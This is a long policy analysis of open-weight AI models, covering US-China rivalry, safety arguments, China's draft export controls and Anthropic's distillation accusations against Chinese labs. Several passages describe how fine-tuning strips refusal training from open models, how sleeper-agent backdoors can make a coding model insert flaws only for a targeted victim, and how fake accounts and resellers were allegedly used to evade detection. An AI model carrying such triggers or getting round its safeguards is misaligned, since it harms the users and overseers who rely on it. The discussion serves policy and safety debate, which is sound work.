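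Uren reports that Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the base for its own proprietary model. Moonshot gained prestige and proof that its model was good, but it cannot switch off Anysphere's product.

Supporters can reply that they mean influence over habits, not control over copies. Developers also want the next version, and the supplier decides whether to publish it. China may already be preparing to use that power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which basic models would remain free, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open weights uncritically are only exchanging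 one dependency for another. This dependency is milder than reliance on a closed service, since the old version keeps working while the user looks for a replacement.

Others expect the supplier to gain less. An analysis in Tech Policy Press lists the gains as goodwill, exposure and perhaps some extra business for Chinese cloud companies. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives five explanations for China's strategy, only one of which is prestige and influence. Another is that free models undermine the revenue of American laboratories, an effect that would not depend on users feeling loyal to China.

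The premise about chips is the least certain. Chinese open models can run on Nvidia's hardware, so American chipmakers profit from them too. A national advantage appears only if a country's models become tied to its chips. Cheung and Wang see some sign of this in China, where open weights give domestic chipmakers a model to optimise for. If developers abroad then found that the best free models ran most cheaply on Chinese chips, American chipmakers could lose sales. A strong American open model would give those developers another option, though programmers could adapt it to Chinese chips as well.

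The case for influence is stronger in research, because scientists study the models whose weights they can inspect. But the supplier's competitors can use the results too, so American companies can adopt a Chinese method that becomes an industry standard. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta was still digesting DeepSeek's new techniques and hoped to adopt some of them.

### Values and fine-tuning

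The strong form of the argument about values holds that model weights carry national culture. The text accompanying *Ben Horowitz* (2026), an a16z episode with the firm's co-founder, describes Chinese weights as "encoded values" that will shape how billions of devices interpret subjects such as Tiananmen Square. The Manhattan Institute similarly claims that products built on Chinese models "necessarily inherit" their biases.

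When asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, DeepSeek's R1 evaded the question or gave the official line. Perplexity, an American AI search company, identified about 300 such subjects and collected about 40,000 user prompts in several languages, according to There's AI For That's *R1 1776*. It then fine-tuned R1 on reasoned answers to those prompts and published the new weights on 18 February 2025, about four weeks after DeepSeek released the original.

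Perplexity tested the result with more than 1,000 questions, and had people and language models judge whether the answers were evasive or sanitised. Its model card, *R1 1776*, describes the new model as uncensored and reports that it performed on par with the original in mathematics and reasoning. One company quickly removed much of a model's most conspicuous political content with no measured loss of ability, so such content is not necessarily permanent.

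However, Perplexity designed the tests as well as the training, and both covered subjects already known to be sensitive. Such fine-tuning can miss a slant that nobody has thought to look for. Few developers would go to this trouble, especially with a model of 671 billion weights, and someone who wants a coding assistant has little reason to ask about Tiananmen Square. Most people will therefore probably use a model with whatever values it came with.

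This leaves the weaker premise that the supplier sets a model's default values and most users keep them. That premise applies to American models too. A government that dislikes how gpt-oss discusses free speech can retrain it, just as Perplexity retrained R1. American values would then spread mainly among people who don't object to them, and least in countries where the state promotes rival values.

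### American weights in Chinese hands

Chinese developers can also use any open weights that America publishes for its allies. The South China Morning Post reported in *Meta's Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI* (2024) that many Chinese technology companies still relied on American models, including Llama. Supporters of open weights can reply that this matters less now because China has better open models of its own, so one more American release adds little to what its developers can do.

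The reply works while America is behind, but the objection grows stronger as the policy succeeds. If American open models became the best in the world, as Zuckerberg wants, Chinese developers would have more to gain from them. They could run the models on their own machines and collect as many answers as they liked for distillation, and no American company could stop them by closing their accounts.

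One option is to publish good models and keep the best ones closed. The Chinese analyst Sun Zhanqing, writing in the business outlet Huxiu (2026), thinks America is already moving towards this two-track strategy, with closed models keeping the lead in ability while open ones compete to win developers and set standards. This would limit what China learns, but it would also make the open models less attractive, and developers can choose a Chinese model if the American one isn't good enough.

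American developers also learn from Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built on them. The country that is behind gains more from such an exchange, and in open weights that country is currently the United States.

### Hedlin's argument from safety

Hedlin accepts the usual safety objections to open weights. But a ban in America wouldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing, so he wants the United States to make open models safer. The country has strong safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. It could develop ways to remove dangerous abilities from a model, or safeguards that are harder to strip out, and spread them through its own releases. It could also share these methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

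He also argues that if both countries published frontier open models, each would give something up by agreeing to common safety standards. If only China published them, an American proposal for such standards could look like an attempt to cripple a competitor.

Popularity alone would do little for safety, though. A hospital may switch to a safer American model, but someone planning an attack will look for the least protected model available, however few people use it. Hedlin's argument therefore depends on Chinese developers adopting the American methods or their government accepting common rules. America might be able to share safety methods without leading the market, but leadership would help more with negotiating common rules.

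### Paying for open models, or trading for them

Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment to get these models built. The government would publish criteria for performance and safety, then pay any American laboratory whose open model met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than the $152 million that the NSF and Nvidia committed to Ai2's project in 2025. Signatories of the July letter such as Meta and Nvidia could compete for the money.

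He also suggests that closed laboratories should sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers. Uren describes a similar plan from the two House committees for a national initiative that would combine public computing, shared evaluations, federal purchasing and lawful access to American frontier models for training. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against that access.

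The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation by Chinese companies. The Manhattan Institute, which doesn't sell models, proposes granting this protection in exchange for open-weight releases, rather than paying for them. A laboratory that claimed the protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks irregular releases are a chief reason why developers choose Chinese models. A startup can't plan around an American model if it doesn't know whether there will be a successor.

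The released models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. The institute admits that few models would meet all these conditions. It cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open models are only four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. An American company that waited a year before publishing a model would probably release something weaker than the Chinese models on those tasks. One that published after three months would be giving away a product it was still selling, when evaluators had the most reason to worry about it. If the evaluators held the model back, the company would miss its release date and developers would again be unable to plan.

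## Views that judge open release without regard to nationality

Unlike supporters of American open weights, some people judge open release without regard to who publishes the model. Many safety researchers think that releasing the weights of a highly capable model is risky whether the developer is in San Francisco or Beijing. Many advocates of open source think that open models benefit the whole world, and that dividing them into American and Chinese ones reduces the benefit.

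### The safety argument against open release

Developers of closed models rely partly on safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block answers to dangerous requests. A developer can publish these filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls them trivial to disable.

The remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which researchers have tried to make harder to remove. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites experiments that reversed such protections with fewer than 100 examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to remove safeguards. It concludes that people can undo any model's safeguards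 with enough data and training, so developers can only make removing them harder.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or take it back. The lack of monitoring also makes the risks harder for researchers to study and to weigh against the benefits. Both critics and defenders of open release therefore struggle to support their claims about how much harm it causes.

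If all this is right, a developer has to judge an open model by the most harmful version someone could make from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that a worst-case assessment must include malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss.

Open models can cause harm even when no one intends it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. It also warns that when a few open models underlie a large share of products, a flaw in one of them can cause many failures at once. Widely used closed models have the same problem, but their developer can correct the flaw for all customers in one step.

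People who accept the whole safety argument can still disagree about whether to release a particular model, because the argument doesn't establish how capable a model must be before release becomes unacceptable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. It takes its "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings) from a framework for frontier models in general.

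The question is becoming more urgent. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and by August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the gap at several months. A dangerous ability that appears first in a closed model may soon appear in one that anyone can download, unless every developer near the frontier holds back. American restraint alone would not prevent this. The *Singapore Consensus* calls the management of open-weight risks an "area of mutual interest" because the models spread across borders and no single developer controls them.

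Both the Singapore document and the safety report's update credit open models with benefits, and the update points out that developers of closed systems often adopt techniques first worked out on open ones. These researchers object to the risks created by particular properties of published weights, not to open release itself, and their objection would weaken if someone invented safeguards that survived fine-tuning.

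### Attacks with cheap open models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported evidence of actual misuse in November 2026. It had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers were using agent software designed for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems to find weak points. They combined this software with cheap, efficient open models, or with other models they accessed through illegal resellers. Some attacks put services out of action or breached systems.

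UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that use old methods. They look for systems reachable from the internet and then rapidly try lists of weak passwords. Weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. The NCSC advised that basic security still works and matters more than before.

This supports the safety argument up to a point. Commentators at Lawfare had argued earlier in the year that free open-weight models had become extremely useful for offensive cyber operations, and the NCSC described attackers doing something similar. The marginal risk is that attacks that were already possible become cheaper and faster.

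The resellers complicate the comparison because their customers used models without permission and without downloading any weights. Keeping weights closed evidently doesn't stop every attacker, although a developer can cancel a reseller's accounts after discovering it. The news accounts don't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so they don't show how many would have failed without open weights. The free testing tools also played a part. UA.News notes that the rise coincided with the appearance of Artex and Cairn, two tools that anyone can download and that are software rather than models.

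### Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026

Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, was the only leading American laboratory to decline to sign the July letter against restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the critics on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them.

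Amodei described two dangers, and he worries most about an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States has and using it for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open. The worst case might be a model that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry.

He also worries that models will be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or won't behave as their developers intended. He thinks open weights may be riskier in these respects, for the reasons the safety researchers give, and that "it does not matter whether they come from China or anywhere else". But he sees little use in forbidding American businesses to run Chinese models, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

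He also disputed the July letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The letter's best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where defenders can repair software in days, so both sides could be right about their own examples.

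Amodei asked for three measures instead of a ban, including mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He said that whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

The same test could affect open and closed models very differently, even though it sounds neutral. A closed model that gives dangerous answers can still pass if its developer adds a good filter. Testers who follow the Singapore document's advice would first remove an open model's safeguards, and a highly capable model might then fail every time. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If it couldn't be released, the tests could effectively ban the most capable open models without anyone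 having proposed a ban. He does mention research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open weights safer.

The other two measures do depend on nationality. He wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling. He also wanted the country to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones despite China's shortage of chips. Many of the companies he accused of this publish their weights, but he considered that far less relevant than their support from an authoritarian state.

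In these measures, Amodei judges the developer rather than the act of release. A chip ban would affect Chinese companies equally whether their models were open or closed, harmless or dangerous, while a French company with open models would keep its chips. Whether that distinction reflects evidence about the Chinese state or a stigma on Chinese developers is a separate question from how to judge openness, and Amodei separates the two more carefully than most participants in the debate.

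He also wrote that the tests he proposed would have to be global to be effective, so even China's Communist Party would need to take part. He thought this possible for biological weapons because China also wants to prevent them. The two governments have made progress on a much smaller commitment than letting testers hold back a model. In October they moved closer to a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

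### The charge of commercial motive

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model. In a Bloomberg report, Shepard and Eastland describe the charge more specifically as lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors who threaten companies with closed models. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

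The argument resumed in August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture" through rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. Sacks compared the resulting agency to the DMV, the state driver-licensing offices known for long queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China, which "will not adopt the same constraints", moved ahead. He said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's side thinks it is too powerful to centralise.

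Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing, which open models only partly reduce, because someone still has to pay to train and run them. He wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

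Kahn sided mostly with Amodei, observing that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The example counters the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but an open-weight developer, unlike a restaurant, lets others run its product independently. A rule such as a duty to monitor users might therefore be expensive for a closed developer but impossible for an open-weight one to meet.

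Anthropic had a commercial interest. Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the price, and all three of Amodei's measures would slow Chinese competitors or raise their costs. The exemptions for small companies help less than they seem to, because open models capable enough to compete with Claude would still have to take the tests. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* adds that critics found Anthropic an awkward opponent of distillation after it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

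The commercial explanation is incomplete, however. Google and OpenAI also earn their money from closed models, yet both signed the letter. Amodei argued against banning American companies from using Chinese open models, the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly. Safety researchers with no model to sell make the same points about recall, monitoring and safeguards, so the argument can be judged without settling Anthropic's motives. A company with a commercial stake could do the most to tilt the rules in its own favour by influencing the details of the tests.

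### Openness as a shared good

The open-source movement treats neutrality between nations as part of the definition of open source. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, does not allow a licence to discriminate against any person or group. A licence that let Americans use a model but excluded Chinese people would therefore not qualify as open source, however generous its other terms. Mozilla likewise criticised sixteen notable open releases on the basis of what their developers had disclosed about training data, not where the developers were based.

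The practical argument is that each user benefits from having all open models available. Hugging Face would have had fewer models to choose from when it had to analyse the July attack if a rule had limited it to American weights.

A national label does not necessarily cause this loss. When the US government encourages an American company to publish a model, people in India and China can download it too, and the shared supply of models grows. The loss comes when governments or companies also exclude foreign models. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan contains a possible example. It promotes open models but also recommends that American AI data centres be free of technology from foreign adversaries, "including software". The Open Source Initiative listed this recommendation among the points its community should know about, but did not object to it. Read broadly, the recommendation could exclude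 Chinese weights from American data centres even if they were published openly.

The London think tank Chatham House objects to the label more directly. Its *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China will supply with every layer of AI technology. The plan's export packages combine chips, models, applications and standards, and Chatham House thinks they would tie partner countries to American technology much as Microsoft Office once did. But it also sees an opportunity for countries like the UK, which could build their own products on the new American open models without upsetting their closest ally. That might be harder with Chinese models.

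Chinese developers benefit from the internationalist view and have obvious reasons to encourage it. Export controls left them short of advanced chips, and publishing weights let programmers around the world improve and optimise their models. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma told GZERO Media that a developer gains "an ecosystem it did not have to build entirely by itself", which is especially useful to a company trying to catch up. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), openness also earned these companies trust and worldwide adoption, at the cost of revenue.

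The same reasoning predicts that a company will publish less once it has caught up, which fits Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Sacks's kind of suspicion therefore applies to advocates of openness too, because developers who are behind have an interest in calling open weights a common good, just as closed developers have an interest in finding them dangerous.

### Xi's case for open AI

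President Xi Jinping presented China's official case at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, ten days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" so that every sector could benefit from AI. He said China had always been committed to providing "international public goods" in AI, and wanted to help Global South countries so that unequal access would not create a "new historical injustice". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept".

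Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* notes that Xi criticised the United States without naming it. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, was more direct. The day before the speech, it wrote that China wanted to build "another order" around an open-source ecosystem. By then 29 countries had joined the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had just launched.

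Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional blocs, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. These offers, rather than open weights, made up most of what he promised. China can limit them to chosen partners and withdraw them later, whereas anyone can keep a published model.

Xi's appeal to openness also had limits at home. In October 2023 China restricted access to Hugging Face, which displeased the Chinese open-source community, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. In the month of Xi's speech, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some leading Chinese models.

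### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft covers a model's weights, source code and architecture if the model was trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

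According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, exceeded 2 trillion parameters, and the next releases from DeepSeek and Z.ai could well do so too. The third condition is the loosest, because a model could qualify by ranking high on any of several measures, including how often people use it.

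The draft treats the ways in which foreigners might use such a model quite differently:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Restricted, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Licenses unpublished weights to a foreign company | Ordinary export licence |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Restricted, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
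| Offers the model abroad through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |

The exemption for published technology is consistent with Xi's speech, but it does not cover new models, because a model enters the public domain only when it is released, and the draft restricts that release. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

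The ministry has promised to make such releases easy. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying automatic licensing would support open-source development and let exports proceed once a company had registered. A temporary registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to the state-affiliated account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

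Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, concludes that Beijing's priority is to monitor releases, not to obstruct them. But there is no procedure yet for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, and the ministry has used slow licensing as a weapon before, when it held up rare earth exports in 2025. Colville argues that the draft would let officials delay or block the best open releases at will. He calls it a blow to the principles of open-source research, whose community has relied on peer review instead of official permission.

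The spokesperson said the controls were needed because criminals or other non-state groups could obtain AI that writes malicious code or attacks critical infrastructure, which is close to Amodei's second worry. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the ministry also insisted the measures were not aimed at any country. The computing threshold is the same as the one in California's law on frontier AI. Sacks had predicted in August that China would not accept the constraints Amodei wanted. By October, Beijing was at least proposing to review powerful models before they left the country, though an export licence isn't a safety test.

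Safety explains only part of the draft. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly a protection of intellectual property, and other items on the list, such as the one on malicious code, as protection of state security. The draft also does not cover online services, although an attacker can misuse a powerful model through those too. It therefore restricts a Chinese company that keeps its weights and sells access, as OpenAI does with its best models, less than one that gives its weights away. If licences really are automatic, the difference will be small, but it conflicts with the preference for open source that Xi expressed in July.

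Participants in China's AI industry reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would limit foreign adoption of their models, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that Indian businesses building on DeepSeek and Qwen now face uncertainty about future releases. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), still described the new list as a proposal.

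## The case that the problem is Chinese origin

Nobody can work out everything a model will do by reading its weights, so users have to rely partly on what they know about the developer. People who welcome American open weights and distrust Chinese ones can argue that if China's government can give a developer orders, the developer's nationality is evidence about its models.

People who warn about Chinese open models often support American ones. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, warned Congress that Chinese open models were creating new security risks and proposed federal prizes for American ones. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Tom Cotton warned of back doors in Chinese weights and urged the administration to nurture open AI, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

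Their case has four grounds: control by Beijing, hidden behaviour, dependence on a rival, and copying. The table lists Beijing's control over data and over content separately, because downloading a model affects them differently.

| Objection | Does it apply to a closed Chinese model? | Does running the weights on one's own servers remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing can obtain users' data | Yes | Yes |
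| The model censors or slants its answers | Yes | No, but the user can retrain it |
| The model hides harmful behaviour | Yes, and outsiders can check less | No, but the user can limit what it can reach |
| A rival controls the supply | Yes, more strongly | Mostly, though not for future versions |
| The developer copied American models | Yes | No |

### Control by Beijing

On 1 August 2025, nine days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, seven Republican senators led by Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about DeepSeek. Their letter cites press reports that American officials believed DeepSeek was supporting China's military and sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus (U.S. Senate, 2025). Fist argued more generally that China's civilian and military sectors are "fused", so the Communist Party can control companies and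 their products from above.

The senators asked Lutnick to evaluate the threat, but the press release from Husted's office, *Husted, Republicans to Commerce Secretary* (2025), called DeepSeek a major national security threat with direct ties to the Communist Party.

Much of the letter's evidence concerns DeepSeek's online service, not copies of R1 running on other companies' machines. The security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys. The senators also asked about Chinese open models "feeding American personal or enterprise data" to the Chinese army, but downloaded weights cannot send data anywhere unless the software around them provides a connection.

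Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need eighteen 80-gigabyte chips even at four bits per weight. A company that can't afford them can rent the model from an American host, which also keeps its data out of China.

A later case shows that a Chinese service can mishandle data without any order from Beijing. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. According to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Çinli AI şirketlerine ağır suçlama*, Anthropic counted about 300,000 such requests from 5,380 fake accounts in ten days. One came from a user with possible links to the Chinese army, who wanted help analysing security camera footage of a person in Chengdu. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot was exposing its customers' data, possibly including the Chinese military's, to an American company, which a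 government in full control would be unlikely to want.

Content control is harder to avoid. Fist testified that DeepSeek's chatbot suppressed some subjects and amplified propaganda that Beijing uses against its critics. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the answers in order to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Behavior learned this way is stored in the weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model.

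Anyone with a copy of an open model can at least look for such habits and train them out, as Perplexity did with R1. A customer of a closed Chinese model can do neither, so someone worried about censorship should prefer an open one. They should also want the government to keep testing for censorship. In August 2026, however, Representative Ro Khanna complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

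### Hidden behaviour

Fist told Congress that developers can build back doors into AI models "that we have no good way of detecting". He cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until they met a particular condition. The condition could be a date or signs that the model was running inside an American organisation. A coding model with such a trigger might write sound software for testers and insert a security flaw only for the intended victim.

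Fist didn't think this was an acute threat while people used Chinese models only as chatbots. He worried more about agents, which carry out tasks such as maintaining software with little supervision. An agent can do damage without first persuading anyone.

The sleeper-agent research establishes that a developer could plant a back door in a model, not that any Chinese developer has. An American developer could plant one too, so the objection to Chinese models rests on motive and on who could order it. A Chinese company would also have reason to refuse or resist such an order, because anyone can keep a copy of the published weights and search it for years with better tools, and a discovery would ruin the company's business abroad. A back door is safer in a closed service, where the operator can switch it on for one customer and remove it afterwards.

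The senators compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress paid to remove from American networks after officials determined that it could contain back doors for espionage. By that precedent, the possibility of a back door is enough to justify removal. But a telephone network depends on its equipment for all its traffic, while a company can use a Chinese model for one task and cut it off from the internet. The company can also restrict which files an agent may open and have people review the agent's code. These precautions limit what a hidden trigger can do, but they don't remove it.

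Cotton wrote that auditing Chinese weights "produces limited assurances". He is right, because no set of tests, including CAISI's measurements of Chinese models, covers every possible trigger. But this means a Chinese developer cannot answer the objection, since a suspicious official could still exclude its model however many tests it passed. Such suspicion can be reasonable for a power grid, where a single failure could be catastrophic. If officials are equally suspicious of a program that summarises public documents, their suspicion looks more like a stigma on the developer than an estimate of risk.

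### Dependence on a rival

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told Lutnick in August that the United States, not China, should provide the "tech stack" that powers AI. The senators had written that China, short of advanced chips, seemed to be embedding open models in applications and services to compete for leadership. Fist added that a first choice of open model could be "sticky" because large organisations take a long time to approve new software.

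Fist's testimony also suggests a limit to this worry. DeepSeek depended on Nvidia's chips and Google's Transformer design, and Fist thought that such dependence gave Washington leverage. But the leverage he described came from export controls on chips. Published weights are more like the Transformer design, which nobody could take back once Google had published it.

Users of closed models are more likely to lose access, even when the supplier is friendly. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. A government can't withdraw a model that customers have already downloaded.

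Users of open models still depend on the supplier for future versions. This is a good reason to have an American alternative ready, but a weak reason to give up a Chinese model that already works. Fist wanted prizes reserved for American developers, and subsidised access to American open models for startups and researchers. These proposals fit that view, since neither would require anyone to stop using DeepSeek.

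### Anthropic's distillation accusations

The complaint about copying is older than Kimi K3. The senators asked in 2025 whether Chinese developers had broken the terms of use of American models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

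Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. The resellers run large networks of accounts, mix distillation requests with ordinary ones, and replace any account that Anthropic closes. Some prompts were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces material for training another model to reason. Others were requests to grade answers, so that the grades could be used as scores in another model's training. Anthropic said it traced Moonshot's campaign through request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

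Anthropic called distillation itself "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objected to the fake accounts and to competitors' use of the results. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, made the same complaint in a memorandum about campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China", and the Chinese embassy dismissed the charge as slander (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). *The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarizes a May essay in which Lambert, the founder of the ATOM Project, argued that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard technique with abuses such as false identities. He feared that this confusion was driving measures against American companies that build on Chinese models.

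### Kimi K3 and the charge against Moonshot

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) compared the market reaction to that of January 2025. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. So many people signed up that Moonshot ran short of computing power and temporarily stopped accepting new users.

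Within a week the Trump administration had accused Moonshot of theft. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that American authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The word normally means a pattern that developers deliberately put into a model's output to make copies recognisable, though Bessent may have meant something looser. The next day Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* adds that he described an internal Moonshot platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand.

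Like the signatories of the July letter, Kratsios defended legitimate distillation, writing that it "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) observed that distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate distillation could let Washington act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights. Bessent warned that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft.

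Moonshot's best-known reply was a joke by its employee Randy Xian, who wrote that since Fable had become public on 1 July, the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's government made the same point about timing. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the charge lacked evidence and a legal basis, and called it a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

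Several American researchers also doubted the charge. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute didn't believe distillation alone could produce such a strong model so soon after Fable, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*. Lambert argued that distillation mainly passes on a model's style, and that if copying were enough, everyone could have built a K3. He said reaching Fable's level takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error, and doing that through a competitor's paid service would be too slow and expensive.

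These are strong arguments against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, but Kratsios made a smaller claim. A developer can add another model's answers in the last stage of training, which takes much less time than the rest. The fifteen days are also less certain than Xian's joke implies, because if the government withdrew Fable in June, some people must have had access to it before 1 July.

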